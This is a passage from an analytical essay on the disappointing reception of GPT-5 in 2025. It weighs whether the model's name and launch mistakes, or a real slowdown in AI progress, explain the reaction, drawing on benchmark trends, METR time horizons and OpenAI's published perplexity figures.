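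People betting on GPT-5's release date needed a definition of GPT-5. A contract listed by the prediction-market site Struct counted any product explicitly named GPT-5, so a weak model with that name would have qualified. The contract also counted a recognised successor to GPT-4, "similar to the progression from GPT-3 to GPT-4", but did not specify how large that progression had to be. It excluded anything called GPT-4.5.

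Some researchers saw much less significance in a new version number. One researcher interviewed for Puck's launch-day article *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) said that scientists keep making minor changes to each other's work, and "when you've had enough of those minor changes, you call it a major release". Someone who thinks of version numbers this way has little reason to expect a leap on any particular day.

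### Expected and perceived performance

Marketing researchers explain this kind of disappointment with expectation-disconfirmation theory, which Richard L. Oliver set out in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). In his model, satisfaction depends on what a buyer expected and on disconfirmation, the gap between that expectation and the performance the buyer perceives. Oliver's two-stage field study of a flu inoculation supported the model both for people who had the injection and for people who did not.

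In the simplest version, satisfaction is perceived performance minus expected performance. Suppose users would rate a developer's model as an improvement of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The developer can choose a modest name, which leads people to expect an improvement of 3, or a grand one, which leads them to expect 9.

| | Modest name | Grand name |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 3 | 9 |
| Perceived improvement | 5 | 5 |
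| Satisfaction | +2 | −4 |

The same model pleases people under one name and disappoints them under the other.

The full theory is less simple, because high expectations can also help a product. They raise satisfaction directly, and they can colour what people perceive. If *A* is the improvement people would perceive without any expectations, *E* the improvement they expect and *P* the one they end up perceiving, a rough version is

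satisfaction = *aE* + *b*(*P* − *E*), where *P* = *A* + *w*(*E* − *A*).

Here *a* is the direct benefit of expecting something good, *b* is the weight of disconfirmation, and *w* is how strongly expectation pulls perception towards it. A grander name lowers satisfaction only if *b*(1 − *w*) is larger than *a*. With the invented values *a* = 0.2, *b* = 1 and *w* = 0.25, users perceive an improvement of 4.5 under the modest name and 6 under the grand one, and their satisfaction is +2.1 and −1.2 respectively. The grand name still lowers satisfaction, but by less than before.

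Hype is therefore a gamble. It can work where quality is hard to judge, because *w* is probably high there, but it is riskier where anyone can spot a failure.

### How expectations rose from 2023 to August 2025

GPT-4's reception raised expectations for its successor, because warnings that the next model might be dangerous also implied that it would be powerful. Within days of GPT-4's release in March 2023, hundreds of experts called for a pause of at least six months in developing more powerful systems, according to CTech's *AI plateau?* (2025).

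Sam Altman then spent much of 2024 criticizing OpenAI's current model while promoting the next one. In March he told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where OpenAI needed to get to. Fortune (2024) reported that he also expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In a talk dated 1 May, reproduced in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), he said he was embarrassed by OpenAI's existing products. Windows Central's *Bill Gates’ 2-Year Prediction* (2025) reports that he also promised "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be smarter than GPT-4.

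Not everyone believed Altman. Windows Central reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in October 2023 that GPT technology had reached a plateau. OpenAI's roadmap of February 2025 also gave people a reason to expect less, since it described GPT-5 as a merger of existing product lines. But few ChatGPT users probably read it, and Altman's later publicity put little emphasis on the merger. Obsolete, for example, cites his claim that the new model had scared him.

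On 6 August 2025, the day before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, with no caption (Asianet Newsable). He also said the launch broadcast would be "longer than usual" because OpenAI had a lot to show (9to5Mac, *How to watch OpenAI’s ‘longer than usual’ GPT-5 reveal*). At the launch, he said GPT-5 was the first model that felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert" on any topic (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025).

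Altman's March 2024 forecast is the easiest of these statements to check, because it gave the size of the improvement. Taken literally, it was roughly right, because on the ECI GPT-5 was about as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above InstructGPT. But GPT-5 was only slightly ahead of o3-pro, so anyone who expected it to improve on the models of July 2025 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor was bound to be disappointed.

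The name and the intermediate releases together caused the disappointment. The number 5 shaped how big an improvement people expected, but the intermediate releases led them to compare GPT-5 with more recent models than GPT-4. If they had compared it with GPT-4, the improvement would have roughly matched the name.

### What reviewers and users concluded

Within five days of GPT-5's release, Futurism cited an Axios review that said the model had "landed with a thud" and an Ars Technica article about a "messy" launch. On 11 August, a University of Edinburgh article asked in its title whether AI had just plateaued.

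Three articles did the most to extend criticism of a poor launch to the whole field. New Scientist inferred from GPT-5's benchmark gains that progress was slowing down. The Financial Times, in "Is AI hitting a wall?", argued that AI companies were now concentrating on products and infrastructure instead of building ever bigger models. Newport gave a technical reason for the slowdown in the New Yorker. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary on his own site, he argues that larger pretraining runs no longer improve models as much as they once did, and that post-training brings narrower improvements.

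Some of the people the press interviewed described almost exactly the gap between expectations and the product in Oliver's theory. Mowshowitz quotes Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, telling the Financial Times that people had expected "something totally new" from GPT-5 and had not really got it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told CTech that the improvements were "much more marginal than I thought". These remarks are the best direct evidence for the view because they mention expectations as well as the product.

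Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of large language models, fits the theory less well. He called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming", but Newport notes that he had been predicting this outcome for years. If he got what he expected, his disconfirmation was close to zero. He seems to have judged GPT-5 against what OpenAI had promised rather than what he thought likely. A grand name can therefore bring criticism even from people who never expected the model to live up to it.

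Ordinary users had more concrete complaints. CTech reports that GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry" and, when shown a picture of a zebra with five legs, answered that zebras have four. In the most popular post on OpenAI's own Reddit forum, a user accused the company of caring more about costs than about new capabilities. When Altman asked Reddit users whether GPT-5 wrote worse than its predecessors, most said yes, and one compared it to "asking a math professor to be Emily Dickinson". Platformer, however, found the new models clearly better than OpenAI's earlier ones at both creative writing and coding.

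Simple mistakes like these probably did more harm because Altman had promised an expert with a doctorate. Any user could tell that GPT-5 had miscounted the b's in "blueberry", but most couldn't see its gains in advanced mathematics.

OpenAI's odds swung widely in prediction markets on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August 2025. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the text leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, decided the result. Google won and OpenAI lost, as Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows. One trader had bet against OpenAI at 26.8 cents for a payout of a dollar, which implies that OpenAI then had about a 73% chance. Another had bet on OpenAI at 16.2 cents, which implies about a 16% chance.

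Those prices are undated, so they can't show how much of the swing came from the launch. The market was also a poor test of whether GPT-5 disappointed people. Its rules excluded "style control", a correction for the length and formatting of answers. Shortly after the launch, Wildeford saw GPT-5 slightly ahead of Google's Gemini on the same site, so Google's win may have depended on that rule or on later votes.

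### On trend, but below the promise

Wildeford thought GPT-5 should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. He had based his own expectations on past trends rather than the name. His statistical model predicted that METR would measure a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, which is about two months behind his prediction if the horizon doubles every six or seven months. Other tests gave him a similar impression. GPT-5 advanced the record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, about as much as the trend suggested, but it did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

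His forecast shows how much the verdict on GPT-5 depended on the standard used. The model was only slightly late relative to the trend, but it was a failure when judged against what its name led people to expect.

But being "on trend" was not a demanding test. Wildeford's 90% interval ran from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and the best earlier model already had a horizon of a little under two hours. GPT-5 could have merely matched that model and still landed inside the interval. One release provides little evidence about a trend, which weakens the claim that GPT-5 showed a plateau as much as the claim that it showed steady progress.

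Wildeford did change his mind about one possibility, that reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress during 2025. The demonstration of o3 in December 2024 had suggested it might. If it had done so, he wrote, GPT-5 "should have leapt". People who had expected such fast progress had a good reason to be disappointed, whatever OpenAI called the model.

### The broken router and the missing models

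OpenAI also made mistakes at the launch that would have annoyed people whatever the model was called. The broadcast included mislabelled charts, one of which made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Altman called this a "mega chart screwup". The two larger mistakes concerned the router, which chose between the fast model and the reasoning model, and the sudden removal of older models from ChatGPT.

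The router broke on launch day. On 8 August, Altman said the fault had made GPT-5 seem dumber than it was, Windows Central reports. He promised higher usage limits for paying subscribers and a clearer indication of which model was answering. The problem outlasted the repair. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, pointed out that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 topped an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis when its reasoning was set to high, but ranked below GPT-4.1 when it was set to minimal.

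The name did cause confusion here, because it covered two very different models. OpenAI would have had the same trouble if it had given them both a more modest version number.

The router can't explain the whole reception, because people who knew how to get around it were also unimpressed. Wildeford relied on independent benchmark results and specialists he trusted, including the mathematician Daniel Litt, who found no noticeable improvement in mathematical work. TechTalks' *OpenAI's GPT-5* reports that GPT-5 solved 2% of the real research and engineering problems in an internal OpenAI test, the same as o3. On 23 August, two weeks after Altman announced the fixes, Newport was still describing GPT-5 as a failed leap.

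Users were also angry that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. More than 4,000 people signed a petition for its return within days, Newport reports, and many missed its warmer manner. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers the following Tuesday. Altman later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Users who missed GPT-4o were complaining about the service, and would have had the same complaint if its replacement had been called GPT-4.6.

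But the older model's name helped make this complaint look like evidence of a plateau. CTech described GPT-4o as a "more than two-year-old model" and took its return as a sign of how little OpenAI had achieved since. GPT-4o was 15 months old, and OpenAI had updated it since its release. CTech had apparently confused it with the original GPT-4. If a technology reporter could make this mistake, many readers probably did too.

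None of this seems to have driven customers away. Altman told journalists that business demand had doubled after the launch, according to Obsolete. He had a strong incentive to say so, but Mowshowitz also reports that usage went up.

### GPT-4.5 and the limits of a modest name

The reception of GPT-4.5 suggests that the name was not the main problem with GPT-5, since GPT-4.5 also disappointed people despite its more modest name. OpenAI released it in February 2025, and a Fortune headline that day described its capabilities as ones that "already lag competitors". Wildeford recalls that people widely saw it as a disappointment because it did not advance the state of the art. He thinks this was unfair, since GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and OpenAI had not meant it to compete with reasoning models.

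The table compares GPT-5 with other OpenAI releases. The descriptions of how o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 were received are based on Wildeford's account, and the steps come from the ECI figures in the previous section.

| Release | Name | Step over the best earlier model | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Whole number | About 7 points | Astonishment and alarm |
| o1, September–December 2024 | New series | 12.7 points in two steps | Shock at a new kind of model |
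| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Half step | No record | Disappointment |
| o3, April 2025 | New series | 2.5 points | Underwhelming after the December demonstration |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Whole number | 1.3 to 2.5 points | Disappointment and talk of a plateau |

The successful releases improved more on their predecessors than the disappointing ones did, but the two groups didn't differ in type of name. Five releases are too few to be conclusive, especially when one commentator is the source for how three of them were received. Still, they make it hard to argue that people would have been delighted with GPT-5 under a more modest name.

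GPT-4.5 and o3 are weaker evidence against the broader idea that expectations matter, because a version name is only one of several ways to raise them. Expectations for GPT-4.5 were high despite its modest number. Fortune called it "long-awaited", and it had once been a candidate for the name GPT-5. With o3, the expectations came from the December demonstration, which the cheaper April model did not match.

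The number in the name does seem to have affected how far people generalised. Fortune's headline about GPT-4.5 was a verdict on one company's model, while the headlines about GPT-5 were verdicts on AI. In the Financial Times, Marcus called GPT-5 a "central icon of the entire scaling approach", meaning the strategy of improving AI by making models bigger. It is hard to imagine anyone saying this about a model called o4. The name probably helps explain why a bad first week for OpenAI became a story about the whole technology. The launch faults made that week worse, but they don't explain why the criticism spread to AI in general.

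However, a different name would not have solved OpenAI's problem. Altman had been making promises about "GPT-5" since at least March 2024, before OpenAI had decided which model would get the name. If the company had released the August model as GPT-4.6, people would have asked where GPT-5 was, 29 months after GPT-4. OpenAI would then have had to keep those promises with its next model, after another few months of waiting.

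The name also doesn't explain why OpenAI had no model that lived up to it. Wildeford repeats a rumour that the company considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, then o1, then o3, but found that each fell short of what it wanted. He guesses that OpenAI eventually gave up on the big leap and released a GPT-5 because the pressure to have one had become too great.

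## The view that the slowdown was real and the names followed it

Sceptics can turn the argument about GPT-5's name around. If OpenAI went 29 months without using the name because no model deserved it, the slowdown came first and the names merely recorded it. Sceptics usually make this case in pieces, but its steps are roughly these:

1. A developer knows how good a model is before it settles on a name.
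2. It saves whole numbers for large gains, since a grand name on a weak model would disappoint customers.
3. A long wait for the next whole number is therefore evidence that no model has brought a large gain.
4. So the modest names, the long wait and the disappointed users are all symptoms of slower progress.

The argument has real evidence behind it, most of it from the autumn of 2024.

### Orion and the "wall" of November 2024

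In May 2024 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that Orion, a model then in training, would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes The Information's report of his remarks. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but by the end it had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

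OpenAI finished the first round of training Orion in September. In a Bloomberg report reprinted by TechCentral, sources said Orion did poorly on programming questions that were not in its training data, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. The company also tried training it on text generated by other models (synthetic data), but employees said this made Orion too similar to those models.

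The Information first reported in early November that improvement in the "basic building blocks" of AI products appeared to be slowing. Reuters then quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg added that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal hopes and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

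The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* described a slower rate of improvement as an industry-wide "ceiling". Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit* took its headline from a remark to Bloomberg by Margaret Mitchell, a scientist at Hugging Face.

The outlets also used different baselines. The Information's sources compared Orion's gain with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Bloomberg's compared it with the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On the ECI, the first jump is about three times the size of the second, even when measured from InstructGPT instead of the original GPT-3. A model could therefore fall well short of the larger jump and still be a big advance. Bloomberg's version was more damning, but it compared Orion with OpenAI's existing models, which were already better than the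 original GPT-4. Futurism attributed the GPT-3 comparison to Bloomberg, so its readers could not have noticed the difference.

These accounts came from anonymous employees describing an unfinished model, but they turned out to be largely right. OpenAI spent months on Orion's post-training and released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which set no record on the ECI. *A Bear Case*, an online essay, took GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 as apparent confirmation that pretraining faced steep diminishing returns. It still predicted progress, but of a kind that would have less and less to do with models seeming generally smarter.

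Orion fits well with the view that the names followed the slowdown. OpenAI saw the results, judged them too weak for the name GPT-5 and called the model GPT-4.5. Altman had already told Reddit users that GPT-5 would not be among the releases of late 2024.

It fits the idea of a general stall much less well. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months before the "wall" stories, and it released the full o1 a few weeks after them. These releases brought the largest steps on the ECI between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An OpenAI employee quoted by the Marketing AI Institute responded to the reports by pointing out that there were now two kinds of scaling, one during training and one while the model works on an answer. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a poor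 guide to most uses of a chatbot, but o1's results in mathematics and programming also suggested that longer thinking helps.

Platformer judged at the time that the reports seemed technically accurate but were easy to misread. Altman's post, "There is no wall", could also easily be misread, because it did not specify whether he meant pretraining or AI progress overall. Pretraining may well have hit a wall while the models kept improving.

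### Why Claude 3.5 Opus never came out

Anthropic is a second case. In the months after it released Claude 3, it updated the two smaller models but not Opus. On its website, Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". By October, Simon Willison and others had noticed that the promise was gone from the site.

Two people familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Anthropic had run into difficulties with the model. One said that Anthropic had trained it and found it better than the older Opus, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost. A company spokesman explained the website differently, saying that marketing had decided to show only available models with benchmark results. Dario Amodei still planned to release the model but would not give a date.

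These accounts don't really conflict, because the spokesman explained why some words had disappeared from a web page, not why the model was never released. The anonymous explanation is more informative and is partly about money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's own intermediate release, already beat Claude 3 Opus at a much lower price, so a 3.5 Opus had to beat the new Sonnet by enough to justify a higher price. Anthropic may also have used the large model without selling it, for instance to help train smaller ones, though Bloomberg's sources did not claim this.

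Claude 3.5 Opus is an awkward case for the naming argument. Anthropic announced the name before it had a model it was willing to sell, because its scheme of sizes and generations already determined what the next Opus would be called. When the results fell short, Anthropic withheld the model instead of releasing it under a name that implied less progress. Developers can therefore keep weak results out of the public record, which makes names a poor guide to how often they fail.

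### Do whole numbers follow large gains?

OpenAI was using the name GPT-5 nearly six months before it released the model. Altman's February 2025 roadmap already gave the name to the combined system and its timing as "weeks/months", according to eWeek. OpenAI had some results to go on by then, since outside testers already had access to o3 for safety checks. But it kept the name even after it changed its plans and released o3 separately. By that point, OpenAI seems to have kept the name more because it had promised a GPT-5 than because of how it judged the finished model.

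The idea that OpenAI saves whole numbers for large gains fits the evidence even less well. By the rounded METR time horizons that Timothy B. Lee gives in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), o1 managed tasks ten times as long as GPT-4 could, but OpenAI left "GPT" out of its name. GPT-5 got the whole number, but it managed tasks only four and a half times as long as o1 could, and part of that gain had already come with o3.

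John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, told Puck that GPT-5 did not deserve its name: "This is GPT-4.2." He meant this as criticism of the model, but it also undermines the argument that OpenAI gave whole numbers only to large gains, because under that rule OpenAI would have named the model GPT-4.2 if Licato's assessment was right.

In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence" and the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Yet the version number rose by only half a step. Brockman was selling a product, so he may have overstated the advance, but if OpenAI chose names to match its own view of its models, it probably wouldn't have called this one 5.5.

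A defender of this view could reply that OpenAI did mark o1 as a large gain, by starting a new series and resetting the counter to 1. That is true, so names do carry some information about results. But it also means that a long wait for GPT-5 is weak evidence of a slowdown, because large gains could arrive under other names in the meantime.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the naming policy matters. Suppose a wait as long as GPT-5's has an 80% chance of occurring if progress is slow, and a 30% chance if progress is fast and OpenAI always gives a large gain the next whole number. The wait then multiplies the odds of a slowdown by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If OpenAI instead gives half of its large gains some other name, the chance of such a wait when progress is fast rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. The wait then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, which is almost no evidence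 of a slowdown.

The release dates don't support the sceptics' view either. The wait for GPT-4 was five months longer than the wait for GPT-5, and few people now regard the years before GPT-4 as a slowdown. A long wait can also have causes other than weak results. Altman told Reddit users in late 2024 that OpenAI could not release as many models in parallel as it wanted and faced hard decisions about computing power.

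So Orion supports the claim that a developer can withhold a planned version number from a model because of a poor result, but it doesn't justify judging the state of AI progress by version numbers.

### What the sceptics think has slowed

The sceptics have better arguments than the one from names, but they don't all mean the same thing by a slowdown.

In October 2023 Bill Gates made his remark about a plateau, and for some time he looked right. Between GPT-4's release and June 2024, the best score on the ECI rose by less than four points. Then o1 came out, and by August 2025 the best score had risen by more than 20 points. That month Joe Wilkins of Futurism, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, still cited Gates as someone who had seen the plateau coming. The index shows a slow period after GPT-4, but that period ended before the "wall" coverage began.

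David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Puck on the day of GPT-5's release that improvements were "not as dramatic as those first couple of releases". This is hard to dispute as a description of how each release felt, but measurements put the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about the same size as the previous gap. Bader also thought that real improvements were becoming harder to achieve, which could be true even if developers kept achieving them.

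Cal Newport makes the more technical argument that the pattern in the 2020 paper on scaling laws held as far as GPT-4 and then stopped, leaving developers with the narrower gains of post-training. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* notes that the 2020 researchers had shown the pattern only for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of up to 23 billion tokens, and had no theory to predict how far it would continue.

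Newport is probably right that the improvements became narrower, since reasoning models improved most in mathematics and programming, but narrow gains can still be large. The scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, not how useful people find it, so they could still hold even though Orion failed to impress. Amodei, who helped write the 2020 paper, called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain.

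Gary Marcus doubts that better scores mean more useful models. After GPT-5's release, he told the New Yorker that he didn't hear many companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024. In May 2026, when METR's chart showed Claude Mythos Preview reaching a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar when reliability is the main problem. He also credited much of the recent advance to tools around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that verify its work, rather than to bigger models.

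Marcus's point about reliability lowers the level of METR's curve more than its slope, and he says himself that the 80% version has the same general shape. At GPT-5's launch, tdo (2025) posted METR figures in *tdko's Shortform* that gave the model an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the best earlier models. METR's chart later put Mythos Preview at about four hours, though on a revised set of tasks. If Marcus is right about the tools, that would count against relying on bigger models alone, but it wouldn't show that AI systems had stopped improving.

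The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published a sceptical report in November 2026. It concluded that new, high-quality data was running short and that computing power for the most advanced models cost too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way" and found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns.

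The same panel did not think progress had stalled. It concluded that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, as Smith reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026). The panel expected the limits on data and computing power to shift progress towards reasoning, not to end it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which houses AI100, had already concluded in *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), published in April, that AI capability was not plateauing.

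These statements are compatible if "slowdown" can refer either to the improvement from each extra unit of data or computing power or to the overall pace of improvement. The first may shrink while developers spend so much more that the models improve as fast as before, or faster. The ECI is consistent with this. The best score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Since August 2025 it has risen by 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024.

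In April 2026, even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" compared with what he had expected. He also promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term".

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has units of equal size, so he would accept neither side's arithmetic. This is a fair warning about comparing 10 points with 16, and it applies equally to any claim that progress has slowed.

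### Naam's case against the benchmarks

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam raises a harder problem, that benchmarks may have become less representative of real work. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he doubts that it will soon improve itself in a runaway loop. He thinks the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

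In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* examined records of real work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google had published figures on how often their AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) succeed at tasks of various lengths. From these, Naam estimated the agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. He then estimated the 80% horizon that such models would have on METR's benchmark, using a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The benchmark estimates were 33 times the real-work estimate for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google.

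There were already reasons to expect such a gap. METR's tasks are clearer and easier to check than most paid work. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that none of the tasks involve working with other agents and few penalize mistakes.

Part of Naam's gap, however, comes from how the tasks are timed. METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the task's field may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold, but a full tenfold correction would shrink them to about threefold and fourfold. His benchmark figures are also extrapolations. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, while the highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours.

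Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which matters more because a constant gap would not change the rate of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task in March and October. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from those rates, calculated by fitting an S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses and treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

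| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the length of task that OpenAI's agents can handle doubled about every five months, close to the four months in METR's original trend. At 80% success, it hardly grew. Two success rates per month are too few to determine a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's widening gap depends heavily on the 80% standard. That standard suits work that nobody checks, but a researcher who supervises several agents and discards their failures can gain a lot from a 50% success rate.

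OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rates would understate the agents' improvement if researchers handed over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit an agent. The type of task matters because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI also reports more research activity, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that this doesn't establish that science is moving faster.

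METR has begun to test this itself. Its update of November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's summary of the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

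These results give Naam and Marcus good reason to distrust forecasts that use benchmark trends to predict performance in ordinary work. But OpenAI's monthly records begin in January 2026, so they cannot show whether benchmarks overstated the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or whether the models of 2025 disappointed people at work for the reason Marcus suspected.

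## Training compute and pretraining loss behind the version numbers

Benchmark scores and work records describe models after every phase of training. They can't show whether pretraining had stalled, as Ilya Sutskever and Cal Newport believed, while post-training kept the scores rising. For a long time, outsiders could investigate that question only with estimates of training compute. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of the base models.

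### Where the compute went

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released only six months earlier. This is probably because reasoning training had become a better use of compute than pretraining, since post-training was still such a small part of the total that tripling it added little to it.

That advantage could not last. Suppose a developer spends 95 units of compute on pretraining and 5 on post-training, the upper end of Epoch's estimate for models without reasoning training. Raising post-training to 95 units multiplies it by 19 but less than doubles the total. Another 19-fold increase in post-training would multiply the total by ten. A commenter in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an online discussion from the second half of 2025, makes a similar point. They thought reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in scale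 for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5, and that this might explain the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons. If so, the acceleration was a one-time gain that moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

Developers had turned away from ever larger models even before o1. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from late 2024, describes a year in which they mostly released smaller models with surprisingly strong results. Google, for example, said that the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed at about the level of its largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Prices explain much of the appeal, since a company had little reason to sell a large model if it could get most of that model's ability into a small one. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

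The same article cites a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved with scale as expected, but that Anthropic withheld it and used it to produce training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This contradicts what Bloomberg's sources said about the model. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion, but OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 about two months later, so that account was at best incomplete. If the firm was right about Anthropic, a developer could improve its pretraining while the public saw only a better mid-sized model. Compute estimates can't settle the matter because they measure how much compute a developer used, not how good the resulting base model was.

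### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI has long tracked the quality of its base models with a single number. The model reads text that it did not see in training and, at each position, gives every possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its error at that position is −ln *pᵢ*. Log-perplexity is the average error over all *N* tokens:

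*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power *L*.

Suppose a line of code continues with three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The errors are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03. If a better model doubles the third probability to 20% and leaves the other two unchanged, the average falls by 0.23, to 0.80.

HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* illustrates perplexity with a model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates and so has a perplexity of 10. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. No model can reach that on real text, because real text often has several natural continuations.

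Every model is evaluated on the same test data from OpenAI's own codebase. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, chose these numbers because the company relies on them most, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He published them partly to propose limits on AI development based on perplexity.

### Thirteen models on one scale

OpenAI released figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The table lists the loss levels that Pachocki discusses in his post and one that Microsoft measured on the same data. The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

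| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began answering long-standing mathematical questions | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

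Only 0.08 in log-perplexity separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, but few people who have used both would call the difference between them small. Pachocki associates log-perplexities below 0.8 with "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. He also says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Log-perplexity can therefore be used to rank base models, but not to predict how much a given improvement will impress people.

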